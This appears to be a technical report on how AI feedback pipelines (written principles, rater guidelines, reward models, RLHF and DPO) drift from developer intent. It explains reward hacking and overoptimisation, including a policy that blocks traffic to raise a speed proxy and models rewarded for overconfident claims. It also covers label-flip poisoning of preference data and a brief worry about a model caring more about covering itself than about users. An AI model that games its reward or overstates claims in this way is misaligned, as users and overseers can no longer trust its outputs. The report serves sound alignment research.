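# From written principles to trained model: how divergence enters and travels through AI feedback pipelines

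## The stages between human intent and a trained model

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question instead of answering it, and it imitates unreliable writers as well as reliable ones. Developers therefore train it further to get the behaviour they want. Most of what they want is unwritten, but a training algorithm needs examples or numbers, so developers use a series of proxies. They write down principles, turn the principles into instructions for the people or AI models that judge responses, and collect the judgments. Usually they then train a second model on those judgments to score responses, and train the language model to score well.

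The intent is what the developer or the public wants from the model. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and each step that replaces one proxy with another is a link in the chain. Divergence is the difference between what a stage favours and the intent. Later stages may compound divergence (make it larger), carry it through unchanged, or damp it. Which of these happens largely determines how far anyone can rely on a company's published principles as a description of its finished model.

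### One request on its way down the chain

Suppose the owner of a small software firm tells a chatbot that the firm's product cut costs by 30 per cent in a pilot with three customers. Later in the conversation, the owner asks for one confident sentence for the firm's website saying that the product cuts customers' costs by 30 per cent, and adds "no caveats". The chatbot's developers would probably be happy with "Customers in our pilot cut their costs by 30 per cent", which is short, confident and true. Probably none of them thought about this case in advance.

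**Written principles.** At this stage, staff turn internal policies and legal and safety concerns into a text, after a good deal of argument. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much of this work as translation, in which staff simplify and reorganise existing policy while trying to keep its underlying intent. The Model Spec is OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a counterpart called a constitution.

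Both documents bear on the owner's request, but neither settles how Claude or another model should respond. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude not to convey more confidence than it has or create false impressions through selective emphasis. These honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay written on request is not a lie, though Claude "might add a caveat". Website copy is also persuasive writing, but its readers will take the 30 per cent figure as fact, and the constitution treats the possible harm to them separately, as something to weigh against the benefits. In OpenAI's scheme, context alone can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. "No caveats" is explicit, but whoever applies the scheme must decide whether it is an instruction about tone or about facts.

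**Rater guidelines or judge prompt.** A constitution of some eighty pages is too long to weigh for every comparison, so developers condense its principles into instructions for human raters or a prompt for an AI judge. For the owner's request, the instructions might be "prefer the response that follows the user's instructions, and mark down false statements", which leaves out the distinction between sincere and persuasive assertion.

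Condensing written principles can be useful. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, found that even when an AI grader had the Model Spec itself, it graded more accurately with a short rubric, a set of criteria for judging responses to one particular prompt. In one test, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, any response other than one haiku fails. Such a rubric makes one point very clear but gives the rest of the document less emphasis.

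**Judgments.** The inputs are prompts, candidate responses and the instructions, and the output is a set of labels. Suppose a rater compares "Our product cuts your costs by 30 per cent" with the pilot sentence, which comes with a note to the owner about the small sample. The rater picks the blunt version because it follows the request exactly, while the note looks like the caveat the owner declined. The result is a preference pair, which contains two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one, but not the reason for the choice.

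*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair that shows why the missing reason matters. Asked for the name of the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The second answer was preferred. It was more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't distinguish between these qualities, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to favor any of them.

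### From labels to a score

Labels cover only the responses that somebody compared, whereas training needs a verdict on every response the language model might produce. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

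$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent.

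Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on batches of preference pairs.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding a hundred points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the result, so the scale has no fixed zero and no mark for "acceptable". If both responses in a pair are bad, the label still raises the score of one of them. The fitted model must also score responses that no rater compared. If raters tended to choose the blunter advertising copy, their labels would fit both a narrow rule (leave out caveats in slogans when the user asks) and a broad one (unhedged prose is better). A model that learned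 the broad rule would also give higher scores to overconfident medical advice.

### From a score to a policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing responses. In reinforcement learning the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Pursuing the score alone invites trouble, since the policy may drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

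$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\; -\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ to all possible responses to a prompt $x$. Prompts come from a distribution $\rho$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically the same language model after it has learned to imitate human-written example answers and before any reward training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. (Elsewhere in this report, "divergence" means departure from intent.) The positive number $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, and the whole second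 term is called the KL penalty.

The penalty weight $\tau$ determines how strongly training amplifies the raters' preferences. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. If two responses differ in score by one point, which corresponds to raters splitting 73 to 27, training with $\tau = 1$ multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 2.7, the same as the odds among the raters. With $\tau = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a moderate majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the model's behaviour. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but a weak penalty still pushes in this direction. The same pressure drives overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

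The KL penalty also contains no information about the intent. It keeps the policy close to the reference model, including its tendencies from pretraining, good or bad. If the reference model already leans towards promotional exaggeration, the penalty helps preserve that tendency.

### How every stage can succeed and the whole fail

Each stage produces a proxy that becomes the next stage's goal. Raters try to apply the guidelines, training fits the reward model to the raters' labels, and reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score. Each step also has its own measure of success. Raters can agree with one another, the reward model can predict new labels accurately, and the policy can earn high scores, even though the firm's website ends up with a sweeping claim based on three customers.

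*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between the true objective $r^{\star}(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and the proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$. The reward is misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the true objective. A gap that is the same for every response is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the owner's case, the reward model ranks the pilot sentence second, although the intent ranks it first. A developer who tests the reward model against more labels from the same raters will not detect this error, because comparing a stage with the one just before it cannot reveal a divergence that entered earlier.

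### Which links each pipeline has

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human intent reaches the trained model through human raters and a reward model. Other pipelines replace or omit some of these stages.

| Pipeline | Working instructions | Judgments | Separate reward model | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Rater guidelines | Human preference pairs | Yes | Reward score, with KL penalty |
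| Constitution-based RLAIF | Judge prompt containing written principles | AI preference pairs | Usually | Reward score, with KL penalty |
| Rubric rewards | List of separately scored criteria | AI scores for single responses | Usually none | The judge's score |
| Direct preference training | Rater guidelines or judge prompt | Human or AI preference pairs | None | The pairs themselves |
| Training on the principles | Prompts for writing documents and examples | None required | None | Text that explains the principles or shows them in use |

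In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the judge applies written principles. Using an AI judge makes judgments cheap and lets developers put the principles in the judge's prompt word for word. Wang and colleagues object that RLAIF trains the policy towards one model's approximation of human values, so the policy inherits that model's blind spots. Rubric rewards break the judgment into separate criteria, such as "one sentence" and "no false figure", and use the resulting score directly as the reward, so a response earns nothing for qualities the rubric omits.

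Direct preference training, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the main example, uses the algebra above to skip the separate reward model. Because the exact solution ties each score to a ratio of probabilities, the developer can replace $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\tau \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and fit the policy to the pairs in a single step. The leftover constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This removes one fitted model from the chain, but the policy is still trained on the pair in which the rater preferred the blunt claim.

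The method in the last row of the table doesn't use judgments. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a model on synthetic documents, some of them fictional stories and others direct discussions of who Claude is, and then on a small set of chat transcripts to get it used to conversation. This chain is short, but another model writes the documents, and that model's interpretation of the principles becomes the new proxy.

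### What the developers say about their documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their written principles in training, but they describe the connection differently. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the first draft, OpenAI planned to use the text as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF, and only to explore whether models could learn from it directly. By March 2026, OpenAI called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It is written mainly for people, it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, and different parts of it require different training techniques.

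The company also gives four reasons why its models depart from the text. Training may lag behind revisions, it may accidentally teach inconsistent behaviour, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. All four problems arise after the document is written. But in the same post, OpenAI lists ambiguous wording among its reasons for revising the document, and so concedes that the text can also fail to capture the intent. The revision of 18 August 2026, announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, a category that comes close to the owner's 30 per cent.

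Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude to read. The company's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, states that it uses the constitution "at various stages of the training process". Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data for future versions: material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. In terms of the table, Anthropic combines AI judgments with training on the principles. Anthropic also warns readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. Neither company discloses how much it uses each method, so an outsider who notices an odd trait in a model cannot trace it to a particular stage.

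### Two expectations about the chain

Some researchers expect errors to accumulate during training. Wang and colleagues argue that compressing many-sided human goals into a single score creates blind spots, that optimisation drives the policy into them, and that repeated rounds of training can make them permanent as the evaluator and policy adapt to each other. They expect the effect to grow as models become more capable. Askell and colleagues worry that a small flaw in one rule could also grow into a broad trait. If training taught Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that did not serve the person, the model might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

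Correction from above may instead keep errors in check, an idea related to what John and colleagues called a proxy cascade in their 2023 work on proxy failure. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority over all other training and guidance. OpenAI treats trained-in behaviour that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug, and it checks finished models directly against the document, which can reveal a mistake by a rater or a reward model however it arose. On this test, Guo and Wolfe report compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and between 80 and 89 per cent for five later models. Part of the rise reflects changes to the Spec after the older models were trained, but Guo and Wolfe also see real improvement.

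Such a check can reduce the divergence that enters in the stages after the document. It does much less to reduce divergence between the document and the intent, because the grader works from the same text, with a rubric that somebody had to write. If the rubric for the owner's request read "one confident sentence, no caveats", the blunt claim would pass.

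## How errors combine along a chain of proxies

Four small errors in a row may leave a reward model close to the developer's intent or make it worse than useless, depending on the size of each error and how the errors relate to one another.

We can treat the stages from intent to reward model as five scoring functions, $S_0$ to $S_4$, each of which gives a number to any response. The intent's score $S_0$ is the mark the developer would give with full information and unlimited time. The principles' score $S_1$ is the mark a careful reader would give using only the document. $S_2$ is the score for the rater guidelines and $S_3$ the score for the judge, so four links join the five functions. The reward model, $S_4$, already works this way, while the other scores are idealisations.

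To compare two of the stages, we can score a large set of responses from the reference model at both. We subtract each prompt's average score, which has no effect on training, and rescale both sets of scores to have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the stages is then the average product of their scores. It equals 1 if the stages agree completely and −1 if one stage's scores are the negatives of the other's.

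### Four links at 0.9

Suppose the principles correlate with the intent at $a$, and the guidelines correlate with the principles at $b$. The correlation between intent and guidelines is then

$$\rho_{02} = ab + c\,\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the part of the intent that the principles miss and the part of the guidelines that does not come from the principles. If what the guidelines add is unrelated to what the principles miss, $c$ is zero and the correlations simply multiply. Two links of 0.9 then give an overall correlation of 0.81, and four give $0.9^4$, about 0.66.

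$c$ need not be zero. With $a = b = 0.9$, the end-to-end correlation over two links can be anything from 0.62 (when $c = -1$) to 1 (when $c = 1$). The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* derives these limits and shows that both can be reached.

For longer chains, we can picture each scoring function as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation between two functions equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (Castano, Paksoy and Zhang, 2014) proves that these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the first and third arrows is at most the angle between the first and second plus the angle between the second and third. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8 degrees. Four such turns in the same direction add up to about 103.4 degrees,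 which gives the first and last functions a correlation of about −0.23.

| Links of 0.9 | Errors independent | Errors fully aligned | Errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 1 |

So even if every stage agrees closely with the one before, the chain can end in a reward model that tends to prefer responses the developer would reject. Ruling this out for four links without knowing anything about $c$ would require a correlation above 0.92 at every link.

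Better links reduce the loss in correlation, but its size still depends on whether the links' errors are independent or aligned. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that two links with correlations of at least $1-\epsilon$ guarantee an end-to-end correlation of only $1-4\epsilon$. If the errors were independent, the loss would be about $2\epsilon$. In general, the loss grows in proportion to the number of links when errors are independent and to the square of that number when they align. Four links with correlations of 0.99 give an end-to-end correlation of 0.96 with independent errors and 0.84 with aligned ones.

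### When errors align and when they cancel

The LessWrong post also argues for treating the product as a default. If the arrows point in random directions, subject only to the two known correlations, the expected end-to-end correlation is exactly $ab$. But a training pipeline is hardly random, because the same company writes the principles and the guidelines, and the same family of language models may draft the rubric, judge the responses and supply the starting weights for the reward model.

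In the software owner's case, the principles didn't state that visitors to the firm's website should not come away with a false belief, though this was part of the intent. A rater who has been misled by advertising may take this into account anyway. That rater departs from the guidelines but moves closer to the intent, so the errors partly cancel. A rater who likes punchy copy departs from the guidelines in the opposite direction. If condensing the guidelines had already removed the distinction between sincere and persuasive statements, this preference makes that loss worse.

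Errors tend to align when they share a cause, such as a preference for confident prose that affects the rubric's author, the judge and the reward model. Errors with unrelated causes, such as a lawyer's choice of words in the principles and a tired rater's misclick, tend to be independent. Errors can cancel only if a later stage has some information about the intent that doesn't come through the stage before it.

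Independent errors still lower the correlation at every link, though more slowly than aligned errors do, so independence is not enough for damping. When each link has a correlation of 0.9, the second stage brings the chain closer to the intent only if $c$ exceeds about 0.47. This means that what the guidelines add must correlate fairly well with what the principles missed.

Suppose that in a chain of three stages, neighbouring stages correlate at 0.5 and the two ends correlate at 0.4, well above the 0.25 that comes from multiplying the two neighbouring correlations. According to the LessWrong post, this surplus is evidence of a factor that all three share. In a training pipeline, the factor might be ordinary knowledge of what people want, which raters have from experience and language models pick up in pretraining. A correlation below 0.25 would suggest that the errors align.

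### Noise and bias

The chain of correlations treats every error alike, but some errors disappear when a developer collects more data. Suppose raters prefer the better of two responses with probability $p$, and a random slip reverses each label with probability $e$. The probability that the recorded label favours the better response is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the recorded preference is 0.68. It is weaker than the original but still has the right direction, as it does for any pair whenever $e$ is below one half. With enough labels, the developer can find the right order, and one who knows $e$ can also solve the equation for $p$, the original strength.

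This recovery requires more labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces a version of direct preference optimisation whose training loss corrects for random flips on average. For a simplified class of policies, the paper proves that the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $e$ is the flip rate, $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many pairs when $e = 0.2$, and 25 times as many when $e = 0.4$. The method takes the flip rate as an input, which developers have to tune in practice.

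Without the correction, random noise permanently weakens the measured preferences, even if it preserves their order. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a true preference of 0.8 is a lead of 1.39 points, and flipping 20% of the labels shrinks it to 0.75. Large leads shrink far more. If raters would reject a dangerous answer 999 times in 1,000, the true lead is 6.9 points, but the same noise reduces it to 1.38. A reward model trained on these labels would understate how much worse the dangerous answer is.

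Collecting more labels does not reduce a bias that the raters share. Suppose a single rater's scores correlate with the guidelines at 0.9. If the scores fall short of a perfect correlation only because of independent noise, the average of ten raters correlates at 0.99. If the cause is instead a taste for blunt copy that all the raters share, the average still correlates at 0.9, however many raters are averaged.

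Noise can also turn into bias when its rate varies from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the flip rate as a function of the responses, including their length and how hard they are to read, because raters make more mistakes on demanding comparisons. Once the flip rate for a pair passes one half, the recorded preference reverses. For example, if the true probability of preferring a response is 0.8 and the flip rate is 0.7, the recorded probability is 0.38. Adding raters would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

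Xu and colleagues train a second model to estimate the flip rate of each pair, so that the main model can give doubtful labels less weight or even learn from them in reverse. Their guarantee holds only if those estimates are accurate. But a recorded rate of 0.38 also fits raters who made no mistakes and prefer the other response 62 per cent of the time. The developer cannot tell from that pair's labels which explanation is right, and so has to assume which features of a response cause mistakes.

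Deliberate errors are even harder to remove, because an attacker can pick the labels that matter most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tests defences that trim suspicious pairs from the data. Its mathematical guarantees include one term for the adversarial bias that remains after trimming and another for the bias that the trimming rule introduces into clean data.

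A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data, in contrast to synthetic data, is high in noise and low in bias. If that is right, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge swaps errors that average out for a bias that doesn't. Averaging the ratings of ten copies of the same judge would do little to reduce that bias, because they all share it.

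### Choosing the highest score

So far the scores have only ranked responses. Training selects for the responses with the highest scores. The simplest way to do this is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one that scores highest.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If score and true value are also jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected true value is

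$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] = \rho\, m_n, \qquad m_{16} \approx 1.77$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. With the independent-error chain ($\rho = 0.66$), best-of-16 gains 1.16 standard deviations of true value. With the fully aligned chain ($\rho = -0.23$), it loses 0.41.

The gap between apparent and real improvement widens when selecting from more samples. At $\rho = 0.66$, it is 0.61 standard deviations for 16 samples and 1.11 for 1,000. But the ratio of real to apparent gain stays constant, and more selection always helps as long as $\rho$ is positive. If the distributions are normal, a developer could therefore tolerate quite poor proxies. Overoptimisation requires some departure from this model.

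### Rare but large errors

A reward model could be exactly right except for one response in a thousand, good or bad, to which it gives ten points too many. Over a large sample, the correlation between score and true value is 0.95, higher than for any single link in the chain above. Best-of-16 sampling rarely includes a wrongly scored response and gains an average of 1.74 standard deviations of true value. Best-of-1,000 usually includes one, and a wrongly scored response then always wins, so the average gain falls to 1.37. With 3,000 samples it is about 0.9. The gain falls across these cases because selection is stronger, while the correlation stays the same.

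Even here, extreme selection eventually helps again, because a large enough sample contains many flawed responses and the best of them is selected. This recovery may never happen if the errors can be arbitrarily large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. They examine how the average of $V$ among responses whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ changes as $t$ rises. The result depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

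Suppose the error is independent of true value. If the error has sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected responses grows without bound as selection becomes stronger. If the error has heavy tails and true value has lighter ones, the average falls back to that of an unselected response, because very high scores then come mostly from large errors rather than high quality.

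Heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance that the reference model produces a response scoring above $t$ falls off as $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the share of responses scoring above 1,000 to one in a thousand increases its average score by at least a full point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. At higher thresholds, the same gain requires even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

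Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed errors and found that scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that would let a model score very highly while changing little from its starting point. The reward models were small by today's standards, and scores are only indirect evidence about errors. The result is still puzzling, because independent, light-tailed errors should prevent overoptimisation, yet earlier experiments had measured it.

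Their explanation is that the errors depend on true value, and they give an example of how little dependence it takes. True value is normal. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the reward model makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it makes none. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, so an ordinary check for bias would find nothing wrong. But extreme scores come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors. As the threshold rises from 1 to 3, the average true value of the selected responses falls from about 0.74 standard deviations to 0.34. At still higher thresholds it creeps back towards 1 but never passes it, whereas with independent, light-tailed errors it would grow without bound. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the better of the middling responses need less luck to pass a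 high threshold, so they come to dominate.)

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error on responses like those it was trained on, but they care about regret, the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one they end up with. A small average error does not guarantee small regret, because optimisation changes which responses the policy produces.

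Suppose a harmful type of response makes up one in a million of the reference model's outputs. The reward model mistakenly scores it ten points above everything else, and scores all other responses correctly. The average error is 0.00001 points, and a test set of 10,000 responses would probably contain no example. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies a response's odds by $e^{r/\tau}$, so the harmful type rises to about 2 per cent of outputs with a penalty weight of $\tau = 1$, and to 99.8 per cent with $\tau = 0.5$.

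*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this change of distribution into its definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when the cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone else waited. It did about 25 times worse than the base policy on the true measure, total commuting time.

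The same work proves a lower limit on the true gain, in terms of quantities that a developer can estimate. For a chatbot it reads

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, and it is far more sensitive than the KL divergence to responses that the base policy almost never gives. In the one-in-a-million case at $\tau = 1$, the KL divergence is about 0.2 and the chi-squared divergence about 460.

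In the independent-error chain, $r = 0.66$. Suppose training shifts a normal distribution of proxy scores up by one standard deviation. If true value is jointly normal with the score, it rises by 0.66 standard deviations. If only the correlation is known, the bound guarantees a rise of just 0.02 standard deviations, and it gives no guarantee for any larger shift of this kind. Most of the benefit that a developer might expect from a decent correlation therefore depends on an assumption about how the errors behave among responses that the base policy rarely produces.

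### Goals that leave something out

The errors so far were mistakes about how good a response is. A proxy can also be accurate about everything it covers but leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case in a model where people value $L$ attributes of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve its score.

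Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Suppose also that the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, total utility can climb to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still rise, so the process continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

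Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a much stronger result. Roughly, suppose that gains in some attributes cannot indefinitely make up for a continuing fall in another. Then, for any level of utility, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below that level, provided some missing attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the missing attribute may be unable to fall far enough to leave people worse off. If the recommendation system had started with 2 of each attribute, the same optimisation would have raised the total from 8 to 14.1 and left people better off. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

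Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds when the best achievable state has at least one missing attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance holds when some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

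Actual Balance seems reasonable for a language model that is already fairly honest before reward training. If the reward covers instruction-following and fluency but omits whether third parties end up with true beliefs, the model has honesty to lose, and a model with none would be worse than the one the developer started with. Neth stresses that these results concern the long run and give no rate, so a developer cannot use them to decide how much training is safe. One remedy Neth considers is to stop training when true utility starts to fall. This doesn't require the developer to measure true utility, only to tell whether it is rising or falling.

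### What later stages can restore

Once a link has dropped something, can a later one bring it back? Information theory gives a partial answer. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. If each stage depends on earlier ones only through the stage immediately before it, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(S_0;S_4) \le I(S_0;S_3) \le I(S_0;S_2) \le I(S_0;S_1)$$

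Processing a stage's output cannot increase the information it contains about the intent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flawed evaluator, which may lose the distinction between a valid proof and a fabricated argument by giving both the same score. Training a policy on that score alone then does nothing to favour the proof, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

Divergence can shrink from one stage to the next without violating the inequality, because the inequality concerns how much information a stage carries about the intent, not whether the stage agrees with it. If a reward model reversed the sign of every intended score, it would retain all the information but have a correlation of −1 with the intended scores. A later stage could remove all the divergence by reversing the signs again, without adding any information.

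A later stage can match the intent better than any single input. A reward model trained on 100,000 noisy labels may predict the developer's preferences more accurately than a typical rater, because the noise averages out in training. The inequality limits the reward model only to the information in all the labels combined.

The inequality's most important limitation is its premise, which does not hold for the chain as a whole. Raters bring their own experience to the guidelines, and AI judges and reward models draw on their pretraining, so each has information about human wishes that does not come from the written principles. For example, a judge given only the instruction to "mark down false statements" could still have learned in pretraining that people resent misleading advertisements. These other sources also introduce tastes and prejudices that no developer intended.

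### Measuring one link at a time

Agreement between neighbouring stages is a poor guide to the whole chain, because the overall error depends on how the errors at each stage relate. A better method is to vary one link, hold the others fixed and compare the final results. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for label noise by flipping preference labels at set rates in a dataset of film-review sentiment and in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. At high flip rates, the performance of ordinary direct preference optimisation dropped significantly, while their corrected version held up better. Because they introduced the flips themselves, they could attribute the drop to the labels.

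Laidlaw and colleagues instead varied the last step, keeping a reward model fixed and changing only the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. A language model's true reward started at 16.4. It fell to 9.2 with no penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and to 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty.

Such experiments need a stand-in for the intent at the far end of the chain. In that language-model test, the "true" reward was a larger and more robust reward model. This makes the experiment cheap and repeatable, but it cannot detect errors that both reward models share. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a policy could exploit the larger model under enough optimisation pressure. Careful judgments by people who know the developer's purpose would be a better but expensive yardstick, and the developer would need to collect them on the trained policy's responses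 as well as the reference model's.

Repairing a link can also reveal how its errors relate to those in the other links. Suppose all four links have a correlation of 0.9 and a developer replaces the judge with one that follows the guidelines perfectly. If the errors were independent, the end-to-end correlation should rise from 0.66 to 0.73. A larger rise would suggest that the old judge had been compounding errors from other links. If the correlation falls, the old judge's departures from the guidelines had been making up for something the guidelines lacked. In the extreme two-link case, where the guidelines restore everything that the principles lost, rewriting the guidelines to match the principles exactly would lower the guidelines' correlation with the intent from 1 to 0.9.

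## What written principles and rater guidelines leave open

Written principles can omit something the developer wants, conflict with one another, or use vague terms, and all three problems arise with the software owner's request. Whoever turns the principles into instructions for raters or AI judges has to work with these problems and decide how much weight to give each principle.

### Searching for gaps in the Model Spec

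Developers can look for gaps in their written principles by finding requests that similar models handle differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 300,000 scenarios in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In some versions, the user already leans strongly towards one side. In one request, which the software owner might almost have written, someone about to address a board asks for a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent on IT costs, with no caveats.

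Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used this scale to score the responses. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000.

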